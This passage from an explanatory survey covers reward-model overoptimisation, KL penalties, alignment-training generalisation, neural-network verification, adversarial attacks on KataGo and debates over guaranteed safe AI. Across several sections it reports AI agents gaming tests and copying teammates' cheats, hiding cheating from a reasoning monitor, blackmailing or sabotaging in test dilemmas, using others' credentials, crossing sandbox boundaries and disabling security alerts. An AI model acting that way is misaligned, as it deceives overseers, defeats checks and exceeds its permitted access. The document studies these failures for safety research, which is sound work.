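Gao and colleagues had no clean rule for how the amount of data affects the result. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived one from a simplified model. Suppose that the true scores of possible replies are independent and follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and that a share p of all replies suits any given prompt. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, the average gain over the starting model is at most

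σ√(2 min(K, log(1 + 2pM))).

The term with M reflects limited coverage. M comparisons involve at most 2M replies and give no information about any others, just as a log of crossings by the long route gives no information about the ledge. The policy can therefore do no better than pick the best compared reply that suits the prompt, and the best of n normal draws is at most about √(2 log n) standard deviations above the mean.

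With p = 0.01, the possible gain is limited to 3.3σ for 10,000 comparisons and 4.5σ for a million, so a hundred times as much data raises the limit by just over a third. The divergence worth allowing also grows slowly, from about 5.3 to 9.9. Moving further from the starting model can't raise the limit and risks overoptimisation.

A real reward model generalises from one reply to similar ones, so the independence assumption is false, but the formula still fits well. Aouad and colleagues trained reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on up to 300,000 comparisons made by a gold model with 70 billion parameters. The predicted pattern accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation, and it also held when the labels were noisy. These results concern average quality, and a policy with a high average can still occasionally give a disastrous reply.

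### What a KL penalty does

The usual protection is to charge the policy for moving away from the starting model. Training then maximises

E[r̂(x, y)] − λ KL(π‖π₀),

where λ is the price of a unit of divergence. To solve this, define the policy

π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) exp(r̂(x, y)/λ) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. For any policy π, the penalised objective equals the average of λ log Z(x) minus λ KL(π‖π*). Only the second part depends on π, and it vanishes when π = π*, so π* is the best policy.

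The penalty therefore limits how far the policy can depart from its data. If scores lie between 0 and B, then Z(x) is at least 1 and the exponential is at most exp(B/λ), so no reply becomes more than exp(B/λ) times as likely as it was under the starting model. If the comparisons consist of the starting model's own replies, this also bounds the concentrability coefficient for the training prompts. With B = 1, the bound is 7.4 for λ = 0.5 and about 22,000 for λ = 0.1. A reply that the starting model never gives keeps a probability of zero.

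The divergence also limits how much the reward model can overrate the policy on average. Let e = r̂ − r be its error, and suppose that over the starting model's replies e is normal with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of s. A standard inequality, which Aouad and colleagues use for the first half of their bound, states that for any t > 0

t E[e] under π ≤ KL(π‖π₀) + log E[exp(te)] under π₀.

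For a normal error, the last term is t²s²/2. If the divergence is at most K, dividing by t and choosing t = √(2K)/s gives

E[e] under π ≤ s√(2K).

The bound is nearly tight in the earlier example, in which the highest of a thousand estimates with a standard deviation of 1 was about 3.2 too high. Picking the top-scoring reply out of a thousand gives a divergence of log 1000 − 0.999, or 5.9, so the bound is 3.4.

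### Where the penalty fails

In experiments by Gao and colleagues, policies trained with the penalty got a higher score from the reward model at any given divergence than policies trained without it, but their true score was not measurably better. Stopping training earlier would apparently have worked as well.

The bound on average error also depends on the errors being roughly normally distributed, which may not be true of the errors that matter most for safety. Suppose the starting model gives a certain harmful reply once in a million times, and the reward model scores that reply 100 points above all the others, which score the same as each other. The best penalised policy gives the harmful reply 2.2% of the time with λ = 10 and 99.8% of the time with λ = 5. At λ = 10 the divergence is only about 0.2, so a developer monitoring it would see almost nothing unusual.

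The penalty also does not correct faults in the starting model, because it discourages moving away from bad behaviour as well as good. It is an average over the training prompts, so it does not constrain the policy in other conversations.

Pessimism helps here, as it does with learned transition models. Aouad and colleagues cite several studies in which cautious scores or ensembles of reward models reduced overoptimisation. They also cite a 2023 proof that pessimistic training can succeed where plain training fails, if the data have adequate coverage. Adding another learned judge is less reliable. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which Baker and colleagues added a monitor that read the agents' written reasoning to the training reward. Under strong optimisation, the agents kept cheating but wrote reasoning that hid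 it from the monitor.

For programming tasks, developers often replace the reward model with automated tests, which can also have gaps. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) evaluates 13 leading models on tasks that offer shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step or tampering with the functions that grade the work.

### Alignment training that carries over

Alignment training, which is meant to make a model behave as its developers intend, can include only a tiny share of the situations the model will meet. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied which kinds of training carry over to situations outside the training. In their main test, they placed Anthropic's Claude models in fictional dilemmas where the models could reach a goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of cases.

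Kutasov and colleagues think the misbehaviour came mostly from a gap in the model's safety training, nearly all of which consisted of chats without tools, while the test let the model act through tools. They suggest that in unfamiliar situations the model reverted to patterns from its original training text, which includes a lot of science fiction about dangerous machines. Consistent with this, it misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Faulty rewards in the later training are a less likely explanation, because misbehaviour fell during that training.

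They tried several sets of extra training data.

| Extra training data | Size in tokens | Misbehaviour on the test |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| The AI declines to misbehave in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with replies that discuss ethics and values | About 30 million | About 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million | About 1% |
| The AI advises a user who faces a dilemma | 3 million | About 1% |

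In the advice data, the user is tempted to break a rule and the model only gives advice. Yet training on these data worked as well as training on 28 times as much material modelled on the test. It also improved the results of a separate automated audit, whereas training on test-like dilemmas lowered the test score without reducing misbehaviour on held-out measures. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on such dilemmas, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training.

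Concentrability can't explain why the advice data worked. A chat about someone else's dilemma and a task in which the model can send the blackmail email itself are different states, so κ is infinite. The training carried over because the network generalized from one to the other in a way that nobody specified. The learner discussed earlier could do without data on the best action because its designer had restricted the possible values. Here the designers have no such restriction to check, so they have to find out by experiment which data carry over.

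Small changes to the training data had large effects. Kutasov and colleagues had a model rewrite each piece of advice to fit Claude's constitution, Anthropic's description of how Claude should behave and why. Without that step, misbehaviour was 19% instead of about 1%. In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, and the benefit lasted through later reinforcement learning. They also added descriptions of unneeded tools and more varied instructions to ordinary safety chats, a method close to domain randomisation, and behaviour in the dilemmas improved faster.

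These methods are not expected to stop a model from learning to cheat in training tasks that reward cheating. Most of the experiments used small or medium-sized models, and the test covers only three kinds of misconduct.

Seven months later, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) gave a less hopeful account of the same company's models. Lindsey writes that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the account by Kutasov and colleagues, who were reporting the methods that generalised best. Lindsey also mentions incidents in which Claude and other systems attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions. A model's output may not reveal why it acted, because newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning.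 The team has therefore shifted towards tracing the causes of such behaviour and examining the activity inside the network.

### Agents that copy a teammate's cheat

As with goal misgeneralisation, a language model's fault may stay hidden until the model meets a new situation, which may be as minor as a colleague's work appearing in the conversation. Vaid gave agents programming problems in which one of the visible tests had a wrong expected answer, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade writing code to fit particular tests and told agents to stop and report a task they couldn't complete. Vaid counted an agent as cheating if it made the faulty test pass.

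Most of the 17 experiments used one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna, which cheated in 7% of cases when working alone. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of earlier submissions, each labelled to show whether it had passed the automatic tests. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

The label itself affected how often agents cheated. In one experiment, 96% of agents copied a cheat that had been accepted, but only 68% did so when the record added that an audit had reversed the acceptance. Even a single sentence stating that code passing the visible tests is accepted led 30 of 68 lone agents to cheat. Rejecting cheats only partly protected against copying. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, and 34% of the agents who then saw them also cheated. Agents seem to learn from the record both that cheating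 is allowed and how to do it, and rejecting the cheat removes only the permission.

Only the state changed, since the network's weights stayed the same throughout. Testing these agents one at a time would have given an accurate cheating rate for conversations without a teammate's cheat, but not for conversations with one. The effect also stayed mostly within the conversation. After seeing an accepted cheat, 70% of agents cheated again on a new problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of those whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%.

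Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, with one planted cheater per network and no acceptance labels. Each agent saw the code of six neighbours. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, and the rest 2%. After three rounds, 30% of agents were cheating if the honest agents stayed silent, and 12% if they posted warnings about the faulty test. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

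Among the other models tested, gpt-4.1 cheated in 9% of cases and gpt-5.6-terra in 17% when the record contained no cheat. Adding one accepted cheat to the record raised these rates to 86% and 58%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, also shown an accepted cheat, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. So the weakness isn't inherent in language models, though Vaid notes that another study found an earlier Claude model more prone to copying than the OpenAI model it was compared with. The experiments used only programming problems with a known fault, and most started from a planted cheat.

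However, cheating has also spread without anyone planting it. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes agents that were trying to prove mathematical conjectures. One found a way to redefine a conjecture's symbols to make it trivially true, so that its proof passed the automatic check. The platform added every accepted proof to a shared library, where other agents looking for good techniques found the fraudulent ones.

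Vaid recommends labelling work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests, and evaluating models when they can see other agents' graded work. The first removes some of the dangerous states, and the second improves test coverage.

### Which robotics remedies transfer

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents*, argue that developers of language-model agents are rediscovering problems that robotics already has methods for. For example, in tests where a model has to call a tool on a user's behalf, GPT-5's error rate rose from 13.5% to 28.5% when the instructions changed from English to Chinese, and Qwen3-Next-80B's rose from 5.5% to 46.5%. The models often chose the right tool but filled in a field in Chinese where the software expected English.

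Liu and colleagues sort such differences by the parts of the MDP and suggest a remedy for each.

| Part | What changes after deployment | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | Typing errors, other languages, badly transcribed speech | Vary the input in training |
| Action | Overlapping tools, misleading tool names, delays | Add decoy tools in training; filter unsafe commands |
| Transition | Timeouts, incomplete results | Vary the failure rate; learn to correct simulated tool results |
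| Reward | Fees and waiting time | Count these costs in the reward |

Domain randomisation should transfer most easily. A developer can vary the rate of timeouts much as a robotics engineer varies friction, and can raise that rate gradually in a curriculum. But *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* is a research agenda and reports no new experiments. The best support among the results above is the small improvement that Kutasov and colleagues got from adding unneeded tools.

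### No agreed list of unsafe states

Shields transfer less well to language models, because a shield needs a specification of what must never happen. The water tank must never overflow or run dry. There is no such specification for an agent that works on a company's computers. Deleting a file may be what the user asked for, or it may destroy the only copy of somebody else's work.

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a real case in which a user told an agent not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. The agent took this to include monitoring notifications and disabled security alerts. A rule against changing notification settings would have prevented this, but someone would have had to anticipate the need for it, and it would also block users who want their settings changed.

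Developers can train another model to recognise unsafe commands in context. Because this shield is learned, it has the same weaknesses as a reward model, and the proofs for shields built from a specification don't apply to it. Liu and colleagues point to a system that uses formal verification to check an agent's commands against explicit safety policies, but it can enforce only the policies that people have written down.

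### No compact transition model

The robust shield for Pac-Man needed an impractical number of samples for a few thousand states. A language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has far more states, since there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible texts of 1,000 tokens. A robot with a camera also has an enormous number of states, but physics describes most of its motion with a few quantities, such as mass and friction, and designers can put a range on each. Nobody has a short list of parameters that describes how a colleague will reply or what a website will return, so it isn't clear what an uncertainty set for these responses would contain.

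To test a new language model on recorded work, OpenAI has a second language model simulate the tools' responses, using a snapshot of the files and the original tool calls. This simulator can generate a response to almost any command, but its error has no known bound. The simulation lemma and the guarantees for robust MDPs require such a bound.

Unlike the ledge robot, a language model may notice from inconsistent responses that its environment is artificial, and may then act differently. This doesn't always make its behavior look better. In an OpenAI study, models that often reasoned about being tested heeded warnings more in real use than in comparable tests. Models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in real use, so the tests were more useful for ranking models than for predicting how often each would misbehave.

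The simplest restrictions from robotics require neither a list of unsafe states nor a transition model. Just as two posts keep a robot off the ledge, denying an agent access to the payments system prevents it from making a payment, whatever the conversation contains. But a capable agent may find a way around a restriction. OpenAI's audits found models that used other people's credentials to finish a task and tried to cross the boundary of a sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain them, to recover lost data. Designers therefore have to keep such credentials out of the agent's reach, because an agent that is only told not to use them can still do so.

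## What design before deployment cannot settle

Designers can keep a password out of an agent's reach only if they know where every copy of it is. Every design-time measure depends on some assumption like this, and the assumption can be wrong in ways that no calculation within the design would reveal. Trained policies are also hard to verify, and their environments change after the designers have finished.

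### What a guarantee takes for granted

A safety guarantee limits the chance of harm only if its assumptions hold. The robust shield's guarantee assumes that the true transition probabilities lie within the uncertainty set, that the shield's simplified states include everything that affects safety, and that the specification covers the right harms. The proof doesn't show that these assumptions are true. If the designers listed only falls as a harm, a shield that keeps the chance of a fall below 2% can still let the robot run over somebody's foot.

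Let q be the guaranteed limit on the chance of harm, p the probability that at least one assumption is false, and h the chance of harm in that case. Then

P(harm) ≤ q + ph.

If q is one in a million, p is 1% and h is 10%, the limit on the total is about 0.1%, a thousand times q. Proving a q of one in a billion instead would leave that limit almost unchanged. A p of 1% is also optimistic, since five independent assumptions that are each 99% likely to be true give a p of 4.9%.

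Bridge designs also depend on assumptions, such as those about steel and traffic, and people test them. But some assumptions are much easier to test than others. Designers can measure the pipe to check that a tank never fills by more than 2 litres per second. To check that the fall rate is below 5%, they need at least 59 crossings of the ledge. No test can show that a list of hazards is complete. Designers may therefore do better to replace an assumption that is hard to check with one that is easier to check, even if the guaranteed figure gets worse.

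The guarantee may also cover less than it seems to. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026) point out in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* that a policy can pass a check on every decision and still reach an unsafe state, because small errors add up over a run. Most methods that check whole runs assume that the environment's dynamics are known or accurately approximated. Marzari and colleagues list how to give tractable guarantees without that assumption as an open question.

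### The cost of caution

Designers can make p smaller by assuming less, for example by widening the uncertainty set, but this lowers performance. If the true fall rate at the ledge is 1%, a robot that allows for 5% gives up a return of 0.9 on every crossing.

Caution can also cause accidents, because the alternative has risks too. Suppose the long route crosses a road where vehicles hit the robot on 2% of crossings. The designers know this figure from traffic records, but they know only that the ledge's fall rate is between 0% and 5%. If both accidents are equally bad, planning for the worst case sends the robot across the road. If the true fall rate is 1%, the cautious robot has twice as many accidents as one that takes the ledge.

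Inaction is not a general solution either. An insulin pump that withholds a dose can harm the patient, and the agent that interpreted a ban on Slack messages too broadly disabled security alerts.

The argument for starting cautiously is that people can correct too much caution later. If they notice late deliveries, they can relax the limits, whereas a robot that has gone over the edge is lost. This is how As and colleagues recommend setting SPiDR's penalty. But somebody has to measure how much time the caution loses, and a robot that never takes the ledge collects no data on how long that route takes.

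### Why networks are hard to verify

Formal verification can show whether a trained network behaves as intended in every state the designers have considered. A verifier takes the network, a region of inputs and a set of unsafe outputs, and determines whether any input in the region produces an unsafe output. For the ledge robot, the region might be all positions within 30 centimetres of the edge, and the unsafe output might be a command to move forward.

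Many networks consist of ReLU units, which leave positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. Fixing which units output zero leaves a linear problem that a computer can solve quickly. But 100 units have about 10³⁰ combinations of zero and non-zero outputs. Verifying these networks is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) shows that the problem remains NP-hard for networks with just one layer. *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022) identifies flaws in the original proofs of NP-completeness and repairs them.

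A policy acts many times, which makes the question harder. Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026), in *Iterated Narrow Networks*, studied ReLU networks with only four units per layer, in which each output becomes the next input. They asked whether any starting point in a given region ever leads to a given target region, such as a set of unsafe states. The answer depends on the limit on the number of steps:

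- Measured against the number of steps itself, the problem is NP-complete.
- Measured against the length of the written limit, it is NEXP-complete. A million has only seven digits, so a short question can concern a very long run. No algorithm can answer every such question in a time that grows only as a power of the question's length.
- With no limit on the steps, the problem is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can solve every case at all.

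The proof turns any computer program into a network that imitates it. The network stores the program's memory, a string of 0s and 1s, as a single number in base 4, with the digit 1 standing for 0 and the digit 3 for 1. The string 01 becomes 1/4 + 3/16 = 0.4375. Strings that begin with 0 give numbers up to 0.5 and strings that begin with 1 give at least 0.75, so the network can use the gap to read the first symbol. Most numbers in the starting region don't encode any string, so the network permanently sets a flag when it reads an invalid digit, which keeps these numbers from producing false answers. If a verifier could always determine whether such a network reaches its target, it could also determine whether any given program ever stops. Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this.

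These results concern the worst case, and designers can choose a network that is easier to verify. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026), for example, uses controllers that divide their inputs into finitely many cells, which makes analyzing repeated steps much more scalable. Even an undecidable problem can have easy instances, such as showing that a robot that cannot move will never reach the ledge.

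### How large a network the tools can handle

An annual competition gives some idea of what people try to verify in practice. The table shows some of the networks in the 2026 round, taken from *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026).

| Task | Parameters | Inputs that can vary |
|---|---|---|
| Stability of a drone controller | 275 | 6 |
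| Safety certificates for control systems | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 |
| Steering an aircraft on a taxiway | 203,000 | 4 |
| Classifying photographs | 138 million | 150,000 |

These are the sizes of the test networks, and the tools may not have answered every question about them. Some questions about the largest network involve changing only one pixel. The sizes were the same a year earlier, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). The tools are becoming easier to build. In two months, two researchers used the AI coding tool Claude Code to build the verifier that came second in 2026.

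A proof about a network may also not hold on the computer that runs it, because many verifiers assume exact arithmetic while real hardware rounds numbers. Ladner and colleagues had to tighten the competition's rules because a violation very close to the boundary can appear or disappear depending on how the numbers are rounded.

The competition mostly concerns single decisions. A sister event tests tools on a controller and its environment together, but with much smaller networks. In the 2026 round, the largest controllers had about 500 neurons and the longest run lasted 40 seconds (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026, *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*). One of the four tools, CORA, verified 14 of 23 cases, found violations in seven and could not decide two. It verified a controller that balances a pole on a cart, but only for about 2.6% of the specified range of starting states.

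One of the undecided cases was a spacecraft docking controller trained by reinforcement learning. For each step, CORA computes a set that contains every state the system could be in. The set is always slightly too large, and each step starts from the previous set, so the excess grows. Simulated dockings looked stable, but the set grew so large that CORA could not rule out a violation.

Training a controller on sets of states instead of single points can make it easier to verify. CORA took 412 seconds to verify an ordinary navigation controller and 2.3 seconds to verify one of the same size trained on sets.

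Some methods also avoid following a run step by step. *Vancomycert* (2026), a case study of drug delivery, describes a method that first proves that a system stays safe forever if its controller obeys certain limits in every state. A verifier then only has to check that each of the network's decisions obeys those limits. For robots whose planners have millions of neurons, *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (2025) puts a small verified controller around the large network, which removes the need to verify the planner itself.

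These methods make verification practical for more systems than one might expect from the complexity results, but they prove safety only in a model of the environment. For the docking spacecraft, the equations of motion are an approximation.

### A blind spot in a superhuman Go program

In the board game Go, players take turns placing stones and capture groups by surrounding them. KataGo, a program that learned mostly by playing against itself, is far stronger than any human. The rules of Go are fixed and can be simulated exactly, so if KataGo loses, model mismatch cannot be the reason.

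In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program solely to beat a frozen copy of the Go program KataGo. The attacking program could query KataGo's network for its move in any position. The first attacker got KataGo to end the game too early and won 99.9% of games when KataGo did not look ahead. The researchers added a rule against this and trained another attacker, which exploited a different weakness. It induced KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captured the ring, apparently without KataGo detecting the danger in time.

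This cyclic attack won more than 95% of games against a superhuman version of KataGo, although training the attacker took less than 14% of the computing used to train KataGo. The attacker otherwise played so badly that it lost to human amateurs. Human experts could also learn and use the attack.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*. The first was training on cyclic positions, which KataGo's developer had already introduced. The second was nine rounds in which an attacker and a defender took turns training against each other. The third was a new Go program built with a transformer, which can directly compare distant parts of the board, in case the vulnerability came from KataGo's convolutional network, which works from small neighbourhoods.

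All three defences worked better against the original attack than against new ones. In the table, "visits" are the positions the defending program examines before each move.

| Defence | Attack | Visits | Games won by the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule against ending early | Original cyclic attack | 4,096 | 95.7% |
| None | Original cyclic attack | 10 million | 72% |
| Cyclic positions, December 2023 | New cyclic attack | 4,096 | 65% |
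| Cyclic positions, December 2023 | Non-cyclic "gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| Cyclic positions, May 2024 | Larger cyclic attack | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds | Last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds | Separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds | Separately trained attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Transformer | Adapted cyclic attack | 65,536 | 78% |

The transformer result suggests that the convolutional network did not cause the vulnerability. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play training, which would make this a coverage problem, because in self-play a program meets only opponents that play as it does. The new cyclic attacks differed mainly in the size and arrangement of the stones, which made little difference to human players, but training KataGo on one variant did not reliably protect it against the next.

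The defences did make attacks harder. More search usually helped too. *Beyond the Board* reports that the new attack on the December 2023 network won only 27% of games at 65,536 visits. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack took little computing, and that finding attacks took 18 times as much computing as training against them. They think that if attacks could be found faster, training on enough of them might make a Go program fully robust. *ResTNet* (2024) later reported that a network combining both designs cut the cyclic attack's success rate from 70% to 24%. That is a large improvement against a known attack, but the earlier defences had also done well against the attacks used to train them.

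How much this matters for a robot depends on whether it has an opponent. Nobody picks the gusts that a drone handles worst, so a blind spot like KataGo's might cause an accident only very rarely. If people have a reason to attack a system, its average success rate is a poor measure of its safety. In both cases, the Go results are strong evidence that a system can perform excellently on average and still make simple, disastrous mistakes.

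### Evidence that goes out of date

Opponents also adapt after a program's release. As online players found new kinds of cyclic positions, KataGo's developer added them to the training data. Tests on the older positions could not have shown how well the program would play in the newer ones.

A policy can change even a passive environment. Suppose each crossing wears the ledge slightly and raises the fall rate by 0.01 percentage points. The rate starts at 1%, so a test over the first 50 crossings would measure an average risk of about 1.2%, and the ledge would look like the better route. The rate reaches the break-even point of 1.8% after 80 crossings and 5% after 400. The test result was accurate for the first 50 crossings, but continued use of the ledge then raised the risk. People also adapt to a policy, and pedestrians who learn that a delivery robot always stops may start to step out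 in front of it.

A safety margin allows for some change in the environment. Suppose the cost per step is between 0 and 1, and a policy passes its test with an expected cost return 0.5 below the limit. By Lobel and Parr's bound, the policy stays within the limit as long as the transition probabilities have moved by at most 0.6 percentage points in any state at γ = 0.9. At γ = 0.99, the permitted change is only 0.005 percentage points. Most real changes would do less damage than these worst cases, but a formal guarantee for a long run can cover only very small changes.

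Designers can also include foreseeable changes, such as wear, in the uncertainty set, or schedule new tests. Both depend on a guess about how fast the environment will change, and retesting happens after deployment.

### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers think that AI systems should nonetheless come with formal guarantees. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple and colleagues set out a general plan with three parts: a world model that describes how the system affects its environment, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that provides quantitative assurance that the system meets the specification in the world model. The assurance might be a proof or an upper limit on the probability of a violation. The robust shield for Pac-Man has the same structure on a small scale.

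Under the plan, the model has to include every effect that matters for the specification, but it doesn't have to cover the whole world, which nobody could model. Where feasible, it should overestimate the range of what might happen. The shield for the water tank, for example, uses limits on the flow instead of modeling the physics of pumps or pipes. The plan also allows sets of models and specifications, so designers don't have to commit to just one of each.

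Overestimating the possible outcomes becomes a problem when almost anything could happen. For example, if an agent writes emails for a company, a recipient might respond to any message in a harmful way. A model that includes every possible response therefore cannot rule out harm from any email, and the verifier would approve none. Limiting the probability of harm instead would allow more emails, but the model would then need to predict how people will respond, and the data for this have the same gaps as any other log. There is also no agreed specification of harm for such an agent.

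Designers could narrow the task until they have an adequate model of it. An agent that only sorts incoming mail into folders, and cannot send or delete anything, is much easier to specify. Narrowing is a good solution where the smaller system is still useful, but it gives up much of what makes a general agent attractive.

The two sides therefore disagree mainly about whether any assumptions are weak enough to be true and strong enough to permit useful work. Such assumptions often exist for tanks, aircraft and other machines with well-understood physics, but probably no one can state them today for an agent that deals freely with people and computers. Better verifiers would help much more with these machines than with such an agent, because proving a specification faster does not address hazards missing from it.

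### Safety as a property of the whole system

Researchers in system safety have a broader objection. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) applies Leveson's work on accidents in automated systems to AI. On this view, safety is an emergent property, meaning it depends on how the technology works together with the people and institutions around it, so engineers cannot establish it by examining the policy alone. Dobbe later replied to an international report on AI safety in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025).

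Suppose a site manager removes the two posts that keep the robot off the ledge, because a wide delivery has to get through, and nobody puts them back. The policy was trained with the posts in place, so it never learned to avoid the ledge. Every component still works as designed, and the proof that the robot could not fit between the posts was correct. If the robot falls, the cause is the lack of a rule about who may move the posts and who checks them afterwards.

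Technical measures can reduce how much safety depends on people's behaviour, but they can't remove that dependence entirely. Engineers could set the posts in concrete, or program the robot not to start unless it detects them. Safety standards rightly prefer both measures to a warning sign. But someone first has to foresee that a manager might move the posts, which requires knowing how people use the site. Someone also has to decide who may override the robot when it won't start.

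This objection also applies to guaranteed safe AI, because a complete world model of the site would have to include the manager. If the model allows for any action by the manager, the guarantee can cover very little. If it assumes that the manager follows the rules, the guarantee depends on the organisation enforcing them.

### What monitoring and a fallback add

Monitoring during use can reveal that an assumption has failed, because it collects evidence from the system's actual environment. A simple monitor for the ledge can use the same kind of bets as Dejavu. The designers assumed a fall rate of at most 1%. The monitor starts with a stake of 1, multiplies it by 5 after each fall and by about 0.96 after each clean crossing, and raises an alarm if the stake reaches 20. If the fall rate is 1% or less, the monitor has at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm. If the rate is 5% from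 the start, the alarm comes after about four falls on average.

Four falls may be acceptable for cheap robots, but not for an aircraft. Where accidents are rare or severe, the monitor has to detect warning signs before an accident happens, such as wheels slipping or a braking distance longer than the design assumed. The designers therefore need to know what those signs are.

An alarm prevents harm only if the fallback takes over while the system can still recover, as in SOOPER. The designers therefore have to work out beforehand which states the fallback can recover from.

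If m is the chance that the monitor and fallback fail to prevent harm that a false assumption would otherwise cause, the limit on the total becomes q + pmh, ignoring any harm from the fallback itself. In the earlier example, where p is 1% and h is 10%, a monitor and fallback that fail one time in five would lower the limit from about 0.1% to 0.02%. That improvement depends on the monitor having a separate source of information, because a monitor that uses the same map as the policy will miss the same ledge.
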